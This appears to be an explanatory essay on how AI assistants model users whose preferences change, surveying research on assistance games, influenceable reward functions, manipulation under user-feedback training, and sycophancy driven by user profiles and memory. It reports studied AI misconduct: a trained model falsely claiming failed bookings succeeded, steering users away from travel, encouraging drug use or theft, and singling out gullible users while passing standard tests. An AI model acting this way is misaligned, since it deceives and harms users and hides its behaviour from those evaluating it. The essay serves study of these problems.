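The robot's task is easy if the human already knows the best arm and suggests it more often than any other. The robot can choose whichever arm the human has suggested most often, and its expected regret stays finite however long the game lasts. Helping someone who is still learning is at least as hard as an ordinary bandit problem, where even the best strategy's regret keeps growing, roughly with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

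An assistant that copies a person's most frequent suggestion can fail badly if the person is still learning what they like. Suppose a traveller knows that the train is worth 0.5, and tries an airline whose flights are worth 1 four times in five and 0 otherwise. If the first flight is bad, a traveller who goes by results so far will ask for the train from then on. The assistant can then end up booking the train forever, losing 0.3 per trip on average. Chan and colleagues prove that a better assistant exists as long as the person most often suggests whatever has worked best so far. This assistant makes the person retry every option from time to time, but less and less often, and otherwise follows their most common suggestion. Its average regret per round then shrinks to zero.

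A person who learns badly alone can be the easiest to help. Consider someone who repeats a choice after a good result and switches at random after a bad one. Alone, they never stop abandoning good options. But if they suggest choices to a robot, and every result is either good or bad, the robot can infer from each suggestion exactly how the last choice went. It can then do as well as if it saw the rewards itself.

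The researchers tested this with simulated people choosing among four options over 50 rounds. They trained one assistant for each way of learning, and another that assumed the person already knew the best option and made occasional mistakes. The table shows how much each assistant changed the total reward.

| How the simulated person chooses | Assistant with the correct model | Assistant that assumes they already know |
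|---|---|---|
| Best option so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats after a good result, switches after a bad one | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each option as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might turn out to be very good | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Close to the best possible strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

In four of the five cases, an assistant that assumed people know what they like was worse than no help. The person who repeats and switches had a regret of 3.5 when the assistant had the correct model of how they learn, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner. The loss in the last row reflects imperfect training, since the assistant could have just followed the suggestions. Some assistants with the wrong model of learning also did harm, although the one designed for the first kind of learner helped the next three as well.

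In another version, the robot could choose or let the person choose. It learned to try the options evenly on the person's behalf, then watch what they picked, and finally stick with its best estimate. A travel assistant could similarly suggest a few varied trips early on instead of refining its first guess.

No real people took part, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has access to the strategies people actually use. The game also assumes Wentworth and Lorell's view, because each option's average reward is fixed, so the robot can affect what the person finds out but not what they like. Outside the game, a run of mountain holidays might change what someone likes by giving them a taste for mountains.

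### Whose judgement counts when values change?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, provide a formal treatment of this problem. Their model has states and actions as usual, but also a parameter θ for the person's "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects their judgement, including preferences, beliefs and moods. In the assistance game, θ never changed. Here, the system's action can change both the state of the world and θ. The value of a course of events is

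the sum, over all steps t, of R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

where s_t is the state, a_t is the system's action and R_θ is the reward function of a person in cognitive state θ. The formula is incomplete until someone decides which θ should judge each step.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob currently rates being shown them at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates being shown them at +100. If the system stops, he returns to his original views. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 and the system serves Bob for ten days. The researchers compare eight rules for choosing θ, with the following results.

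| Rule | Whose values judge each day | What the system does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Bob's on that day | Converts him, for −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | Bob's at the end | Converts him, for 10 × 100 = 1,000 | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial | Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone | Locks in whatever he starts with |
| Natural shifts | Those he would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Gives up on helping him improve on them |
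| Constrained real-time | Bob's on that day, but the system may not alter how they develop | Leaves him alone | Rules out all influence, good or bad |
| Myopic | Bob's today, ignoring the future | Leaves him alone | Can't plan, and may still choose clickbait |
| Privileged | One set that the designer picks | Depends on the choice | Someone has to pick |
| Unanimous | Every set he could come to hold | Leaves him alone | Often allows nothing at all |

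Six of the eight rules can protect Bob from conspiracy theories. Suppose instead that Bob hates exercise, and the system can persuade him to go running, which he would come to love. If the numbers are the same, the rules give the same answers, so the rules that protected him now stop the system from helping him take up running. Carroll and colleagues make the general point that changing only the story can make the same influence seem desirable, so the right rule may depend on something that isn't in the mathematics. Most people would probably want to know how the system changed Bob's mind, and whether it told him the truth.

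Judging by Bob's initial values creates another problem if he already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns his values, because it will keep showing them to him. If he lost interest, it would try to renew that interest. Retraining the system regularly may not help, because if Bob is still a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more of the same.

Even choosing the right values can lead to a bad result. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek most wants to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into writing poetry. He hates the life, rating it −10 at every step, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his original self would have approved.

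Changing how far ahead a system plans does not reliably prevent harmful influence. Under the real-time rule, converting Bob increases the total reward only over three days or more, so a system that plans for one or two days has no reason to attempt it. But a short horizon can encourage other harmful influence. Clickbait gets attention immediately but reduces trust later, so only a system that plans further ahead has a reason to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of cases with two possible sets of values, that the real-time rule always favours influence over a long enough horizon if the changed person can be more satisfied on average than the unchanged one.

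Their own proposal, the unanimous rule, allows the system to influence someone only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as the system doing nothing. This protects people well, but in examples like Bob's it permits only inaction. They conclude that designers have to choose between adding value cautiously and making hard judgements about which influence is acceptable. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose wants are changing even without a general theory of how to do it.

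### What training on approval teaches

Existing systems follow some of these rules, though nobody chose them. Carroll and colleagues liken recommender systems that maximise engagement to the real-time rule, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. They liken standard RLHF to the final rule, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it has already affected them. If so, training is likely to reward answers that win the rater over, whether by being good or by flattering them.

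Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when the approval comes from users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play users who gave its replies a thumbs up or down. They then trained it towards the replies these simulated users liked, and repeated the cycle several times.

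One task was booking tickets. The booking tool always failed, but the simulated user couldn't see this and tended to react badly to news of an error. The model learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. It also learned to talk them out of travelling, with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" In other tasks, it learned to agree with extreme political views and to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in the larger Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

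In most of these tests, every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic. So the researchers made only some users exploitable in a task where users discussed personal problems with the chatbot. They described the exploitable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when these were 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could still do this when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

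A model of the user makes this kind of targeting possible, because the system can learn which tricks work on that particular person. Paid raters usually reveal nothing about themselves, so a system trained on their ratings can only learn tricks that work on raters in general.

The obvious remedies worked only partly. Adding standard safety data didn't help much, even at 75% of the training examples. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the model from lying about bookings, but it then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to notice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the problem. When only 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model scored the same on them as the original.

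All the users were simulated, so the study can't show how often real users' approval rewards manipulation. Williams and colleagues argue that it doesn't have to be common, because a small minority of gullible users was enough for the system to learn to manipulate. In the booking task, users don't have to be gullible, because none of them can see the error.

### Does knowing the user make flattery worse?

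Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Because agreement is often the right response, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts a response as sycophantic only when the assistant should have corrected, qualified or resisted what the user said. A language model classified the responses, and it matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 examples.

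The researchers first checked whether people favour agreement when they compare answers. In Anthropic's public dataset, people preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time. This gap of 10.6 points fell to 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on pairs of answers, and to 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries. The gap was often largest where the user was right. But when users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where the less agreeable answer was preferred slightly more often. Who gives the feedback, and how, therefore seems to matter a lot.

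Bhattacharjee and colleagues see this as evidence against the simple claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter. Their case is reasonable but incomplete, because they didn't train any models on these comparisons, and training can magnify a weak preference. In the Anthropic data, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the comparisons in which the two differed. Suppose a reward model learned this as a general bonus for agreement. With the drift penalty k at 0.1, an assistant that initially gave each kind of answer half the time would give the agreeable one 97% of the time after training.

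The researchers trained models on feedback from a language model, which graded answers using instructions that promoted one of 20 values, such as supportiveness or social harmony. Another language model had written the instructions for social harmony, which rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 training steps, Llama 3.2 3B agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time under these instructions and 36.9% under instructions that promoted the opposite values. The researchers had picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to cause trouble. Values picked at random had effects in both directions.

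Information about the user had a larger effect. The researchers wrote 3,298 messages from invented users, each designed to lead an assistant to agree, and gave them to 14 models with different information placed before the message. The table shows how much inappropriate agreement changed on average, compared with giving the model only the message.

| What the model received before the message | Change in percentage points |
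|---|---|
| The user's profile | +6.97 |
| The user's profile, then a long conversation with that user | +3.53 |
| The user's profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| A long conversation with some personal content, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Another user's profile | Little change |
| A long technical conversation | −1.45 |

The profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The users and messages were artificial, so these figures measure how sensitive the models are to a profile, not how often they flatter real people.

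For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 American students spent two weeks using a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for their everyday questions, sending it 90 on average. The researchers then had five models give personal advice, with and without this history, and measured how often the advice was overly agreeable. Adding a memory profile of the student raised this rate by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for GPT 5.1 or Llama 4 Scout, though Llama became 25% more agreeable when given the conversations themselves. Llama also became 15% more agreeable after synthetic conversations unrelated to the student, so not all of the effect comes from knowing the user.

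In the same study, students rated how far explanations of political topics reflected their own views. Giving the model a student's history slanted the explanations further towards that student's views only when the model could infer those views. GPT 4.1 Mini inferred them at least somewhat accurately for 71% of the students, and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%. A more accurate user model can therefore make an assistant worse at telling people things they don't already believe.

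How a system stores information also matters. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested five models on conversations in which a user had revealed a misconception. With each of three memory systems, the models agreed with the misconception more than when they were given the old conversations themselves. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts memories from a conversation. One plausible reason is that a short note keeps what the user believes but omits the discussion of whether it is true.

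These findings are compatible with assistants remembering their users. An assistant should consider a traveller's dislike of early flights when suggesting a flight, but it shouldn't let their belief that an airline never loses bags affect what it says about the airline's record. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding profiles, or summarising them differently, when a task requires correction. That would be easier if the user model stored what a person wants separately from what they think is true.

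### What should an assistant serve?

The simplest approach is for the assistant to follow the person's present preferences. It then doesn't need a theory of what is good for people, and it respects their right to run their own lives. But preferences can change over months, so "present" needs a definition. If it means whatever the person wants at each moment, the assistant can do well by making them want things that are easy to provide. If it means what they wanted when the assistant learned their preferences, the assistant will ignore any later change of mind. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some, and each request reflects her present preference when she makes it.

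Informed preferences are what a person would want if they knew the relevant facts. Following them works well for small mistakes. A traveller who books a flight because they wrongly think it includes a checked bag would surely want the assistant to go by what they would choose if they knew it didn't. More ambitious versions also correct for biases or, like Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004), go by what people would want if they knew more and thought better.

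The main objection to the ambitious versions is that information changes people, and the order in which they learn it may affect how they change. Two people who thought hard about whether to spend their lives in a machine that simulates a perfect world might reach opposite conclusions, and so might one person on two occasions. A designer then has to choose which of the imagined, better-informed selves to serve. The real person may never become any of these selves, and can't easily check a claim about what they would want if they did.

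Reflective endorsement leaves more to the actual person. On this view, an assistant should serve the wants that people stand by after thinking them over, including wants about how they themselves change. This explains why the former smoker's craving counts for less than their wish to be free of it, and why Bob might welcome an assistant that gets him running but object to one that feeds him conspiracy theories.

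But an assistant can change what people endorse as well as learn what they already endorse. Bob endorses conspiracy theories once he believes them, and the man who read a chatbot's account of his values began to agree with it as he read. Asking people to approve changes in advance helps in Bob's case, but it would rule out changes that people are glad of only afterwards. Endorsement is a good guide only if the reflection behind it was fair, which requires a standard for fair reflection. The formal model doesn't help here, because its reward functions can't directly express a preference about how one's own values change.

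Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject all three as the basic target. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that these preferences vary too much between contexts to guide an assistant with a broad role. Learning a reward function can still make sense for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade everything off on one scale. They think a general assistant should instead follow the norms of a good assistant, which the people it affects would negotiate and agree on. Such norms already guide human professionals. For example, a travel agent who invents a booking has done the job badly even if the client is pleased.

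This is the best answer to the manipulation that Williams and colleagues found. It rules out the lie about the booking without settling which of the traveller's preferences are authentic, and it still allows an assistant to change someone's mind by legitimate means, such as telling them something true and relevant.

However, the people who negotiate the norms can also be influenced. Carroll and colleagues note that their model could also apply to a society whose values change. If people spend years with assistants that flatter them, they may come to see flattery as part of a good assistant's job. The developer also has a commercial interest in norms that keep people using its product. The agreed norms may also suit people with unusual values less well than everyone else.

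Even on the role-based view, an assistant still needs a model of what the individual wants. Norms can require it to be honest about fares and to check before buying an expensive ticket, but they don't specify whether this traveller prefers the short flight or the cheap one, so a good assistant has to find that out. The role-based view mainly changes what the assistant may do with that model.
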